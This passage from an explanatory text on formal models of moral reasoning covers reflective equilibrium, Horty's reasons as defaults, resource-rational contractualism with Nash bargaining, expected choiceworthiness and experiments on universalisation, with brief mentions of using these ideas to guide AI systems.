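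- *The commitments*, C, are the sentences the person currently accepts. They can't include a sentence and its negation, but they can contain contradictions that only show up once she draws out what follows. C₀ is the set she starts with.
- *The theory*, T, is a set of sentences that serve as principles. It has to be fully consistent. Its *content* is everything that follows from it, including the principles themselves.

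The *achievement function*, Z, scores the whole state:

Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

The three weights are zero or more and add up to 1. N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

*Account* measures how well the theory fits the commitments. It equals 1 − (D/N)², where D is the total of the penalties for sentences in the pool. The penalty is 1 for each sentence on which the theory and the commitments contradict each other, 1 for each commitment the theory doesn't imply, and 0.3 for each sentence the theory implies but the person hasn't accepted.

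*Systematicity* is higher when a theory's principles are few and imply many sentences. It is 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences in the theory's content)², and an empty theory scores 0. A weakness of the measure is that any theory with a single principle scores 1, even if almost nothing follows from it.

*Faithfulness* measures how far the person has kept to her starting point. Add 1 for each initial commitment that she has dropped or now denies, call the total E, and faithfulness is 1 − (E/N)². New commitments cost nothing. (AI researchers use the word differently, for whether a model's stated reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer.)

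The person then improves her score in alternating steps:

1. Hold the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest Z.
2. Hold the theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest Z.
3. Repeat until neither step changes anything.

When several options tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them, and otherwise picks at random. The process always stops, because every change raises Z and there are only finitely many states. The state where it stops is a *fixed point*.

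A fixed point need not be the best state. She changes either her theory or her commitments at each step, so she can get stuck in a state that she could improve only by changing both together. The state with the highest Z overall is a *global optimum*. Beisbart and colleagues reserve the term *full equilibrium state* for a global optimum in which the theory implies every commitment and nothing else.

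### A trolley case by hand

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example small enough to work through. It uses four sentences from the debate about runaway trolleys:

- s1: A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- s2: A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- s3: A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.
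- s4: One must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

If s4 is true, then s1 and s3 are true and s2 is false. The person starts by accepting s1, s2 and s3. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

First she looks for a theory. If she picks s4 alone, it contradicts her on s2 (a penalty of 1) and she hasn't yet accepted s4 itself (0.3). Account is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. She could also turn her three verdicts into three principles. They fit almost perfectly, but systematicity falls to 0.75. Here are some of the options:

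| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s4 | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| s1, s2 and s3 | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| s1 and s2 | 0.894 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.903 |
| s2 | 0.669 | 1 | 1 | 0.818 |

No other theory beats s4, so she adopts it. Next she adjusts her commitments. If she accepts s4, Z is 0.966 if she keeps s2, 0.991 if she has no view on it, and 0.994, the highest available, if she denies it. So she denies s2, and now thinks the bystander must not divert the trolley. Repeating the two steps changes nothing further, and the result is a full equilibrium state.

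Most people who hear the case think the bystander may divert the trolley, so she has given up a popular verdict to get a neater theory. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made these cases famous, also concluded in 2008 that the bystander may not divert it.

If the same person's weights are instead 0.35 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.55 for faithfulness, she keeps her three verdicts as three separate principles, adds the denial of s4, and stops at a Z of 0.975. Another state scores higher, at 0.978. In that state, s4 is her only principle, and she accepts it alongside all three of her original verdicts, although it contradicts s2. She can't reach that state because she would have to change her theory and her commitments together.

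In this case she is better off stuck, since the top-scoring state contains a contradiction. That state can still score highest because the formula squares the penalties, which makes the penalty for a single conflict small. The penalty is 0.022 for the conflict and 0.025 for the two extra principles.

### What larger simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 random sets of starting commitments on one small structure of arguments. The process reached a global optimum 95% of the time, and three quarters of those optima were full equilibrium states. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested much more varied conditions, with 576,000 set-ups covering 200 random structures of arguments, 36 settings of the weights and four versions of the model. Two of the versions drop the squaring, so that each penalty counts the same, and two let the person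 change only one sentence per step, which is closer to what people can do.

| Version | Fixed points that are global optima | Global optima the process reaches | Fixed points that are full equilibrium states | Fixed points from inconsistent starts that are consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% | 9% | 46% |
| No squaring | 73% | 33% | 23% | 42% |
| Original, one sentence per step | 33% | 27% | 5% | 45% |
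| No squaring, one sentence per step | 45% | 14% | 20% | 64% |

In every version of the process, views that started out consistent were still consistent at 95% or more of the fixed points. Inconsistent views became consistent much less reliably. Freivogel and Cacean call the rates at which they did so satisfactorily high, but three of the four are below half. The last version does better if one counts every possible path instead of every distinct fixed point, because 92% of its paths from inconsistent views end in consistency.

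The results depend heavily on the weights, which these averages don't show. Without squaring, each sentence on which a position goes against the theory lowers the score by αA/N, and each departure from the starting view lowers it by αF/N. The process therefore always removes the inconsistency when account has more weight than faithfulness, and never does when it has less. Of the 36 settings, 16 give account more weight, 16 give faithfulness more weight and 4 weight them equally, so a repair rate of 42% mostly reflects which settings the researchers included. The squared versions change more gradually, but nobody has given a reason for the squaring.

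The simulations used random sentences with no content, whereas a real person's moral views are not random and are far more numerous. One reconstruction of Thomson's 2008 article has 25 sentences, not counting negations. A person can accept, deny or have no view on each, which gives 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) possible sets of commitments to compare in a single step of the original model. Real people have to adjust a few sentences at a time, and Freivogel and Cacean found that the versions of the model that adjust one sentence at a time reach the best state less often as the pool of sentences grows. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, answer that full equilibrium is an ideal that people can approach without reaching. That is fair, but it leaves open whether small steps bring a person closer.

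### Coherent prejudice

The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium might be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". To see this worry in the formal model, suppose a man accepts only one sexist principle and everything that follows from it. His theory accounts for his commitments perfectly, it has a single principle, and he hasn't moved from his starting point. His Z is therefore 1 before he has done any thinking, so the process leaves his views unchanged.

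Defenders reply that this is only a problem for narrow equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun discuss the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of reds makes black more likely. A gambler can bring his bets into agreement with this principle and still be wrong, but if he also accepts probability theory, he has a reason to give the principle up. Similarly, the sexist may have to reconcile his views with evidence about what women can do, or with a theory of how his upbringing produced his opinions. Daniels added that such a background theory needs support independent of the judgements in question. If the man's psychology of women rests on his sexism, their agreement doesn't support either one.

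Beisbart and Brun also concede that coherence can't create credibility from nothing. They think at least some of the surviving commitments need credibility of their own, from sources such as observation or memory, and that coherence can then increase this credibility. They admit that someone still has to show that this process can produce enough credibility.

The reply works for people who consider unwelcome evidence. In the formal model, the modeller supplies the arguments, so nobody in it can avoid one. A real person can search for evidence in the one-sided way Baron describes and never find the fact that would undermine his view. The reply also helps less when the prejudice isn't about facts. If someone is certain that random killing is a duty, no finding in psychology contradicts him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him to a scientist who follows every procedure but will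 not give up creationism. The comparison is reasonable, but the scientist's colleagues can point to fossils, and it is less clear what a moral critic could point to.

### Different starting points and free choices

Two people can use the method correctly and still disagree, and one person can use it correctly on two occasions and reach different conclusions. Beisbart and colleagues give a case in which someone's starting commitments fit two incompatible principles equally well, and a random choice decides which one she ends up with.

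Freivogel tested the model on 13,000 random structures of arguments, with two random starting points for each. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) summarise the results in *Reflective equilibrium*, an introduction to a collection of papers. A given starting point fairly often led to only one result, but different starting points seldom led to the same one. Still, the two positions usually moved closer together, and they contradicted each other much less often at the end than at the beginning. Freivogel also ran all 2,186 possible starting points on each of 30 structures and found far fewer equilibria than starting points, so the model does not accept every position as an equilibrium.

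That is some evidence against the charge of relativism, but it isn't evidence that people converge on the right view. The score favours simple theories, and there are few of those, so people who start with very different views will move towards the same theories whether or not they are true. The study also used only one setting of the weights, which Freivogel had picked because it often produces full equilibrium states.

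In other proposals, people take account of each other's judgements. In a model by Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter, agents can see how others have classified a case. Brun and colleagues report that better-connected groups more often settle on the same principle, but conformity could produce the same result. Folke Tersman argues that if equally capable people reject one of your judgements, you shouldn't count it as a considered judgement. This removes some causes of disagreement, but it also leaves fewer judgements for a theory to fit, so more theories will fit them.

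Another defence is to accept the disagreement. Beisbart and Brun say that a justified belief can be false, so two people can be justified in holding incompatible views. T. M. Scanlon, another defender, suggests that the two go back to the point where their reasoning diverged and ask whether either would now decide differently. This seems right for someone working out her own opinions, but it is less helpful to a government that has to set one rule for elderly drivers.

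The method also leaves the weights open, so Ruth's score can favour a neat principle or her existing opinions. Beisbart and colleagues consider fixing the weights for everyone, varying them by topic, or letting each person set them, but they don't choose among these options. As with the cost of thinking in resource rationality, a theorist should set the weights before seeing the conclusion. She should also check whether small changes to them would alter the conclusion.

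Peter Singer, a utilitarian critic, complains more generally that wide reflective equilibrium is "close to vacuous", since it absorbs any objection as one more thing to consider. Scanlon largely agrees, but says it still bars anyone from declaring a class of judgements beyond question or inadmissible before the process starts. So Ruth must keep everything open to revision, but the method gives her little help in deciding what to revise.

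### Reasons that can be overridden

In the trolley example, the principle s4 has no exceptions, so the person had to give up either s4 or her verdict on the bystander. Many people would say instead that killing someone is always a reason against an act, but that other reasons can outweigh it. The philosopher John Horty developed a logic of such reasons in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012).

Horty treats a reason as a *default rule*, "if X, then normally Y", and ranks some rules above others. A rule is *triggered* if its condition holds, given the facts and the conclusions already drawn. It is *defeated* if a higher-ranking triggered rule supports the opposite conclusion. A person reasons well if the rules she relies on are exactly those that are triggered, undefeated and consistent with her other conclusions.

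Suppose Ruth's father tells her in confidence that an optician has found his eyesight too poor for driving, and he carries on driving. She has these rules:

1. If an optician finds that someone's eyesight is too poor, then it is.
2. If someone tells you something in confidence, keep it to yourself.
3. If someone drives with eyesight that is too poor, tell their doctor.

She ranks rule 3 above rule 2. The optician's finding triggers rule 1, so she concludes that his eyesight is too poor. That triggers rule 3, which defeats rule 2, so she should tell the doctor. Then she learns that the optician mixed up two patients' records. Horty allows reasons for setting another rule aside, and the mix-up is a reason to set aside rule 1. Nothing then triggers rule 3, so rule 2 applies again and she should keep quiet.

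Here a new fact can remove a conclusion that already followed, which never happens in ordinary logic. This is closer to how careful people reason. The structure also puts the factual and moral steps in one chain, so an observer could change a fact and check whether Ruth's conclusion changes as it should. But the ranking doesn't represent how likely or how serious anything is. Rule 1 treats the optician's finding as settled, whereas Bayes' rule would give a probability.

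The logic also leaves open where the ranking comes from. Ruth can have reasons for ranking one rule above another, and Horty's system can represent those reasons as further rules, but she will probably have to test them against cases, as Rawls suggested. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) draws on Horty's work in a design for controlling AI agents that learns from cases. A moral adviser, a person or a committee, tells the system that an act was wrong, for what reason, and what kind of act would have been right. The system gradually builds its theory of reasons from these corrections. In reflective equilibrium, a good principle can also lead a person to change her verdict, but in this design the adviser is the final authority, so a prejudiced adviser would teach the system prejudiced reasons.

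## Moral reasoning as idealised agreement, and the rival standards

Ruth could reach reflective equilibrium about her father's driving without asking him or anyone else. *Contractualists* think the right arrangement is the one that the affected parties would agree to under suitable conditions, so on their view Ruth has to consider what her father and the other people on the road could accept.

Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, take the ideal moral judgement to be the one that rational bargainers would agree to. People can't negotiate every time their interests conflict, so they use shortcuts, such as following a rule or adding up everyone's gains and losses. These usually give a similar result with much less effort. The theory applies Lieder and Griffiths's resource rationality to moral judgement.

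It is mainly a theory of how people actually reason. But a shortcut can only be judged good against some ideal, and critics disagree about whether agreement is the right ideal.

### The Nash bargaining solution

To work out what rational bargainers would agree to, Levine and colleagues use a formula that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Each party has a *fallback*, which is what they get if there is no deal. Their gain from a deal is its value to them minus their fallback. If u₁ and u₂ are the values of the deal to the two parties, and d₁ and d₂ are their fallbacks, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal that maximises the product of the gains:

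(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Neither party may end up below their fallback. The formula also assumes that both can walk away freely before they agree and that neither can back out afterwards.

In the article's example, two people divide ten tokens. Each token is worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. If they can't agree, both get nothing.

| Tokens to first and second | Value to first | Value to second | Sum | Product |
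|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | $0 | $20 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 and 6 | $4 | $12 | 16 | 48 |
| 5 and 5 | $5 | $10 | 15 | 50 |
| 6 and 4 | $6 | $8 | 14 | 48 |
| 10 and 0 | $10 | $0 | 10 | 0 |

The sum is highest when the second person gets every token, but the first person has no reason to agree to that. The product is highest when each person gets five tokens. The total value is then $5 below the highest sum, but both people do better than they would without a deal.

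Roughly, the product rises when a transfer increases one person's gain by a larger percentage than it reduces the other's. At 4 and 6, moving a token from the second person to the first raises his gain by 25% and lowers hers by 17%, so the product rises. At 5 and 5, moving another token would raise his gain and lower hers by the same 20%, and the product would fall.

The second person doesn't get extra tokens for valuing them more. If each were worth $20 to her, every product in the table would be ten times as large, and 5 and 5 would still be the best split. Conveniently, nobody has to compare one person's happiness with another's, but even someone who would benefit enormously from each token gets no more for that reason. The split does depend on how soon a person has enough. If the first person had no use for more than three tokens, he would get three and she would get seven.

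Now suppose the first person could get $2 elsewhere if the talks failed. With 5 and 5, his gain is only $3, and the product is 3 × 10 = 30. With 6 and 4, it is 4 × 8 = 32, and with 7 and 3 it is 5 × 6 = 30. The solution moves to 6 and 4. He gets the extra token because he would now lose less if the talks failed, even though he hasn't contributed more and doesn't need the tokens more than before.

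### Two kinds of shortcut

In the ideal case, everyone affected would sit down together and negotiate about the case in front of them. Levine and colleagues describe two ways to save effort. One is to agree on terms that cover many cases. These can be weights that fix how much each person's welfare counts (a *welfare standard*), or a rule about what to do (an *action standard*). The other is to skip the meeting, either by imagining how it would go or by reusing an earlier answer. Ruth can combine them in nine ways:

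| | Talk it over | Imagine the talk | Reuse an old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *This case only* | Ruth and her father agree that she will drive him to choir tonight | She guesses that he would accept a lift tonight | She drove him the last time it was icy, so she does it again |
| *How much each person's interests count* | They agree that his outings matter as much as her evenings | She asks herself whether he would feel undervalued if she stayed at home | She weighs his outing against her evening in the usual way |
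| *A rule* | They agree that she drives after dark | She asks what would happen if everyone with poor night vision drove after dark | It is dark, so she drives |

*Virtual bargaining* is the imagined negotiation over a single case. For example, someone who wants a granola bar from a colleague's desk can ask himself whether she would say yes. A doctor who operates on an unconscious crash victim similarly presumes that the patient would consent. *Universalisation* means asking "What if everybody did that?" Experimenters have compared both methods with people's judgements.

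On this theory, someone who adds up benefits is using a welfare standard, and someone who refuses to break a promise is using an action standard. Levine and colleagues treat the two standards as approximations of the same bargain, though philosophers usually treat them as rival moralities. Their inspiration is the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that the best versions of the rival theories agree far more than they seem to.

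A rule can approximate a bargain. In the first token case, "split it evenly" gives the Nash solution without any arithmetic. A weighted sum does worse there because no set of weights picks out 5 and 5. If the first person's dollars count less than twice as much as the second's, the sum is highest when the second person gets everything. If they count more than twice as much, it is highest when the first person gets everything. At exactly twice, all the splits tie.

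Adding up everyone's gains and losses works better over a long series of choices, which is part of Levine and colleagues' case for doing it. Suppose Ruth and her father each need ten favours a year, and each favour sets the helper back 1 and benefits the other person 3. If they always choose the option with the higher total, each gains 30 and loses 10, so both would agree to the policy in advance. But if only he needs favours, she loses 10 and gets nothing back. The total is therefore a good guide to what people would agree to only when the gains roughly even out between them.

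### When to override a rule

A rule saves effort each time someone uses it, but it sometimes gives the wrong answer. A rule about one café on one afternoon would rarely be wrong but would hardly ever apply, while "Don't do anything!" always applies but is often wrong. Useful rules fall between these extremes, so they will sometimes give an answer the parties would not have agreed to.

According to Levine and colleagues, people should reconsider a rule when the gain from a better arrangement would exceed the effort they save by following the rule. Suppose working out a new plan takes Ruth and her father 2 units of time and friction. On an ordinary winter evening, the best plan might be better than "Ruth drives after dark" by only 1 unit, so they should keep to the rule. If she has had three glasses of wine, the best plan might be better by 20, and she should call a taxi.

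This raises the regress problem from metareasoning, because Ruth can't know how much better the best plan is without looking for it. She needs signals that are easy to check and suggest a rule may be failing. Levine and colleagues propose two that seem sensible, an unusual situation and high stakes. They also expect people to question a rule when they suspect they would personally do better without it. People probably do this, but it is bad advice, because Ruth would then reopen the agreement whenever she felt tired, even though her father has planned his evening around it.

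Sometimes the world has changed and the rule needs replacing. If a cataract operation restores her father's night vision, Ruth no longer has a reason to drive after dark. At other times the rule is still good in general but needs an exception. Early in the COVID pandemic, people adopted broad rules such as "isolate completely", and later worked out exceptions for small groups and outdoor meetings.

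Knowing what a rule is for helps people tell which exceptions are acceptable. Levine and colleagues give the example of a queue in a coffee shop. A customer who got the wrong drink may go straight to the front, but one who is in a hurry may not, even though skipping the queue might benefit both equally. The queue exists to share out waiting and coffee fairly, and the customer with the wrong drink has already waited.

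A person who overrides a rule also makes it harder for others to predict what she will do. Rules help people coordinate because everyone can see whether someone is following them, while few people can check whether she has correctly worked out what everyone would have agreed to. Ruth should count this against making an exception, especially on the road.

People may not choose between methods in this way. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computing capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process someone uses, partly because quick judgements keep their influence. If so, giving people more time might not move them towards the ideal bargain, although the theory suggests it would.

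### Bargaining power

In June 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the article, along with the authors' response, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026). The response says that the commentaries clarify the theory's limitations, and it revises the theory in light of them. Several critics object to the influence of bargaining power.

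The arithmetic behind the seemingly harmless extra token in the example above also applies to wages. Suppose a day's work is worth $100 to an employer, who could make $80 without this worker, while the worker has no other way to earn money. The Nash solution is a wage of $10. If the employer had no alternative either, the wage for the same work would be $50.

Levine and colleagues discuss this kind of case in the original article and concede that many people think it is wrong to pay someone very little because she has no better option. They reply that many people are also drawn to the opposite view, that any arrangement is acceptable if everyone agreed to it, and that their theory explains this view well. They also suggest that a society might agree on equal rights as a general rule, because people who are strong in one bargain may be weak in another or may not know how strong their position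 will be.

This second reply changes the conditions of the agreement, which matters because two philosophical traditions differ on those conditions. In the review *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux (2025) distinguishes "Hobbesian" contractualism, in which self-interested people cooperate because each gains by it, from "Kantian" contractualism, in which people look for terms they could accept as equals. Philosophers often call the first *contractarianism*. Levine and colleagues use "contractualism" for both. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar criticise Levine and colleagues for conflating the two, and argue that explaining judgements about unequal bargains requires principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest.

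Rawls's version is Kantian. He asks what principles people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they don't know their own wealth, health, abilities or social position. He thought they would choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls meant this for the basic rules of a society, but it is easy to apply to the tokens if people can split them into fractions:

| Standard | Split with no fallback | Split if the first person has a $2 fallback |
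|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 5 and 5 | 6 and 4 |
| Best worst outcome | 6⅔ and 3⅓ | 6⅔ and 3⅓ |

With the third standard, each person gets about $6.67, and the fallback makes no difference. But this result assumes that people behind the veil are extremely cautious. Someone who had an equal chance of being either person and wanted the highest average payoff would choose 0 and 10. So the veil removes bargaining power, but the answer depends on how people should treat risk.

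In T. M. Scanlon's version, the test is whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. People can object to unfairness or a loss of freedom as well as to a loss of welfare. The worker on $10 would probably have a reasonable objection. But Scanlon gives no formula, and two people can disagree about what is reasonable, so his test relies on much of the moral judgement that the Nash formula was supposed to replace.

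Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked participants about two scenarios, each with a Nash-style "rational" outcome. Over 80% considered the outcome immoral in one scenario, and a plurality did in the other. These are only two scenarios, and Le Pargneux describes other experiments in which people's moral judgements favoured the party with more bargaining power. People seem to accept some advantages of a strong position and reject others, so a formula that counts every fallback in full can't accurately describe their judgements.

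Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, argue that a complete theory would also have to address whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just. The Nash formula gives the same result whether a party's fallback comes from hard work, luck or theft.

Their other main objection is about imagined negotiations. Research shows that people in real negotiations tend to think their own case is stronger and fairer than it is, and to expect more agreement from the other side than they get. Some of these misunderstandings remain even after the parties have talked. If Ruth wants her evenings free, she may well imagine her father happily agreeing to take the bus. Because she supplies his answers from her own expectations, he has no chance to refuse, as he could in a real conversation.

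This is a serious problem for using the theory as a guide to careful reasoning, because the imagined conversation is most convenient when nobody is there to correct it. Ruth could reduce the risk by writing down what she expects him to say and then asking him. If she is often wrong about small matters, she should trust her guesses about large ones less.

Fair terms would matter just as much if AI systems did the bargaining. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose the theory as a guide for AI systems. Gabriel and Franklin suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*.

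### Those who can't bargain

Some of those affected by a decision can't take part in any negotiation. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that Levine and colleagues understate how many ordinary moral judgements their theory can't easily explain, including judgements about animals and people who don't exist yet.

Suppose a farmer and a shop agree on a price for eggs from hens in tiny cages. Both gain, and the product of their gains may be as high as possible, but the formula leaves out the hens. One could add a representative who bargains for them, but hens have nothing to trade and can't walk away, so she would have no threat to make. If she still gets them a good deal, it is because the other parties already think hens matter. The same is true of a representative for people in the year 2200.

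The original article partly answers this. Levine and colleagues admit that it is hard to say who should be in the bargain, and they leave parents' duties to their infants outside the theory because an infant has no bargaining power. They suggest that some concern for outsiders spreads from ordinary bargains. For example, a shopkeeper who is polite to regular customers will probably be polite to a tourist who will never come back. Being kind to people who can't return the favour can also improve someone's reputation with potential bargaining partners.

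These suggestions might explain why people care about hens. But if agreement is the standard for good reasoning, and concern for hens is a habit that has spread too far, then a person who thought more carefully would care less about them. Most people who worry about hens would not accept that. A Kantian contractualist could avoid this conclusion by asking what people would agree to if they might turn out to be any of those affected, but she would need a reason to count hens among them.

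Lloyd also thinks that Levine and colleagues overstate how much the rival theories fail to explain. They argue, for instance, that a utilitarian will struggle to explain why a kindergarten teacher puts his pupils first at work and his parents first during the holidays, while a contractualist can say that he agreed to care for the pupils only at work. But a utilitarian could answer that everyone does better if people look after whoever they are responsible for at the time. A utilitarian can also defend keeping promises on the grounds that people plan better when they can rely on each other. These replies may not cover every case, but they make it harder to argue for contractualism from everyday roles and promises.

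### Consequences and moral uncertainty

In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue that other moral theories can be combined with resource rationality in the same way. One is *global consequentialism*, the view that we should judge everything by its consequences, including acts, rules, motives and ways of making decisions. A global consequentialist can recommend a simple rule if following it leads to better results than trying to calculate the consequences.

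The two ideals can lead to the same behaviour. A contractualist may split the tokens evenly because rational bargainers would. A consequentialist may do so because she doesn't know who values them more, and an even split gives the highest expected total if each further token is worth a little less than the last. Once she learns that the second person values every token at $2 and the first at $1, as in the example, she should give them all to the second person, while the contractualist should still divide them equally.

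There is some evidence that people change how they make moral decisions based on the results. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2024) ran an experiment in which following moral rules led to better results for some participants and cost-benefit reasoning did for others. Within 13 decisions, people gave more weight to whichever approach had worked better for them, without being aware of it, and the change carried over to a questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes. A consequentialist model would predict this, but a contractualist model could too if the better results were better for everyone involved, because rational bargainers also care about results. To separate the theories, an experimenter would need cases in which the option with the highest total benefit leaves someone worse off than they would be with no agreement.

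Lieder and colleagues also discuss *expected choiceworthiness*, a standard for people who aren't sure which moral theory is right. A person scores each option by how good it is according to each theory, multiplies each score by her credence in that theory, and adds up the results. If P(Tᵢ) is her credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(A) is the score that theory i gives to option A, then:

Expected choiceworthiness of A = sum over all theories of P(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

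Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which respecting her father's choices matters most, and 0.4 in a theory on which only total welfare matters. She gives her options these scores:

| Option | Respect for choices (0.6) | Total welfare (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −20 | −2.0 |
| Ask him to take an assessment | 6 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Take away his keys | −20 | 12 | −7.2 |

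She should ask him to take the assessment, although neither theory ranks it first. If she followed only the theory she finds more likely, she would do nothing and ignore a 40% chance that doing nothing is a serious mistake.

The calculation extends Bayesian reasoning to moral questions, but it needs a common scale. Ruth has assumed that a point on the welfare theory is worth the same as a point on the other, though neither theory determines how their points compare. If a welfare point were worth less than a fifth of a point on the other theory, doing nothing would score highest, and if it were worth more than about twenty points, taking the keys would. The recommendation stays the same over the wide range between those values, but in a closer case it could depend on a number that nobody knows how to choose.

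Contractualism could be one of the theories in Ruth's table. This gives expected choiceworthiness an advantage over a single ideal, because she can decide about the car without first settling whether agreement or welfare is what ultimately matters. But she still has to set her credences in the theories, and an eye test can't help her do that. She might use reflective equilibrium, but that would bring back its problems with different starting points.

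### Could evidence count against the theory?

The commentaries also question whether the theory can be falsified. If people choose 5 and 5 in the token case, they are bargaining. If they choose 0 and 10, they may be using a welfare standard. If they refuse to touch tokens that belong to someone else, they are following a rule. The theory can account for all three responses, so a single judgement can hardly refute it. A defender can also say that a case is outside the theory's scope, as Levine and colleagues do with victimless wrongs such as eating a forbidden food.

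Researchers have to say in advance which shortcut people will use, just as they have to commit in advance about the effort of thinking. They can then change something that should make people switch. The theory predicts that people will move from rules towards bargaining if the stakes rise. It also predicts that if one person's fallback improves, people's judgements about a fair split will shift in that person's favour. Either prediction could turn out to be false.

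The claim that agreement is the *ideal* behind the shortcuts is harder to test, because a consequentialist can explain many of the same rules. Researchers need cases where the ideals imply different choices, and they need to see which ideal people's judgments move toward when they think harder. If people gave all ten tokens to the second person after more thought, that would be evidence against the contractualist account of their reasoning, though agreement could still be the right ideal.

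A proposal by Kartik Chandra and Max Kleiman-Weiner about how the mind represents contracts could help with the testing. A theory of how people store, compare and revise agreements has to say what form those agreements take in the mind. A computer program such as "If it is dark, Ruth drives" is brittle, because it gives no sensible answer at dusk, or when the moon is bright and the road is empty. People often put vague terms in real agreements so that they can settle the details later, as with the US Constitution's ban on "unreasonable" searches.

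They suggest *probabilistic programs*, which can include uncertainty about the world and about other people's wishes. Ruth's agreement might then be "If he would probably struggle to see the road, Ruth drives", and applying it would mean estimating that probability from the light, the weather and his last eye test.

An explicit format would also let researchers measure how much effort each shortcut takes before they see what people do. Suppose Ruth and her father begin with a separate agreement for each evening, such as choir on Monday and chess on Thursday, and each agreement takes 1 unit of effort to remember. A general rule about driving after dark takes 3.5 units, so they should switch to it when they reach a fourth evening. If a researcher had measured the effort in advance and people were still keeping separate agreements at ten evenings, that model of their reasoning would be wrong.

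## Experiments that compare people's judgements with a model's predictions

If people judge by imagining an agreement, their judgements should change when the likely agreement changes. Psychologists test claims like this by expressing the ideal as a model that outputs a judgement for each case. They then show people many versions of a case and check whether the model predicts their answers better than other models do.

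### How to compare models

Suppose a researcher wants to know how people decide whether Ruth may take her father's car keys. In one model, the answer depends only on how likely he is to crash. In a rival model, it also depends on how much he would lose without the car. The researcher writes stories that vary his eyesight and his distance from the shops separately. If his eyesight is the same in two stories, but people object more to Ruth taking the keys when the shops are four miles away than when they are next door, the risk-only model is wrong.

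When both models predict a change, the researcher has to compare them numerically. Each model gives a probability that a person will call the act acceptable, and it usually has *parameters*, such as how strongly risk affects the judgement. *Fitting* a model means choosing the parameter values that make the recorded answers most probable. A model with many parameters can also fit chance patterns in one sample, so the fairest test is to fit it to some of the answers and predict the rest, which are called *held-out data*. A quicker correction is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly the fitted model accounts for the answers and adds a penalty for each parameter, so a lower score is better.

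An experiment can compare a model only with the alternatives that researchers thought to include, so much of the work of designing one is choosing cases where plausible alternatives make different predictions.

### "What if everyone did that?"

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) tested universalisation with a story about a lake where twenty holidaymakers fish. A new hook lets each of them catch far more. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. Participants judged whether it was acceptable for him to use it.

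In their model, a person compares a world in which nobody uses the hook with one in which everybody who would like to use it does. Let n be the number of people who would use it if they felt free to, and U(n) how well things go for the group when n people do. Then:

P(acceptable) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here τ sets how strongly the difference between the two worlds affects the judgement, and β sets how lenient people are when there is no difference. The phrase "felt free to" matters because society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone can feel free to become one without harm, since few people want to.

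The researchers chose two comparisons that distinguish this model from others. In the first, they varied whether the other 19 holidaymakers wanted the hook. In the second, everybody wanted the hook, and the researchers varied whether the fish could die out. In every version, only John was going to use the hook.

| Model | What makes John's act wrong | Effect of others wanting the hook | Effect of a possible collapse |
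|---|---|---|---|
| Universalisation | Harm if all who want to do it did | Less acceptable | Less acceptable |
| Outcome | Harm from John's own use | None | None |
| Pessimistic outcome | Harm from John's own use, if all the others who want the hook will use it too | None | None |
| Rule | An existing rule | None | None |
| Norm | Other people's disapproval | Less acceptable, if their restraint looks like disapproval | None |

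When none of the others wanted the hook, 76% of participants accepted John's using it, compared with 44% when all of the others wanted it but had decided against it (608 participants in all). In the other comparison, 93% accepted his using it when the fish could not die out and 51% when they could (250 participants). Only universalisation predicts both differences.

These results support the direction of the model's predictions but not its exact formula. If U falls by 1 when the fish die out, setting τ to 1.4 and β to −1.15 gives 76% and 44%, but two adjustable numbers can match almost any two percentages. The researchers therefore ran a harder test, in which 350 people each judged the story with six different numbers of interested people. For some participants the danger zone ran from four to seven users, and for others from ten to thirteen. Wherever the zone was, acceptance fell fastest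 where the number of interested people passed it. A statistical model that included the location of the zone predicted the answers better than a norm-based one that left it out (χ² = 8.64, p = 0.013).

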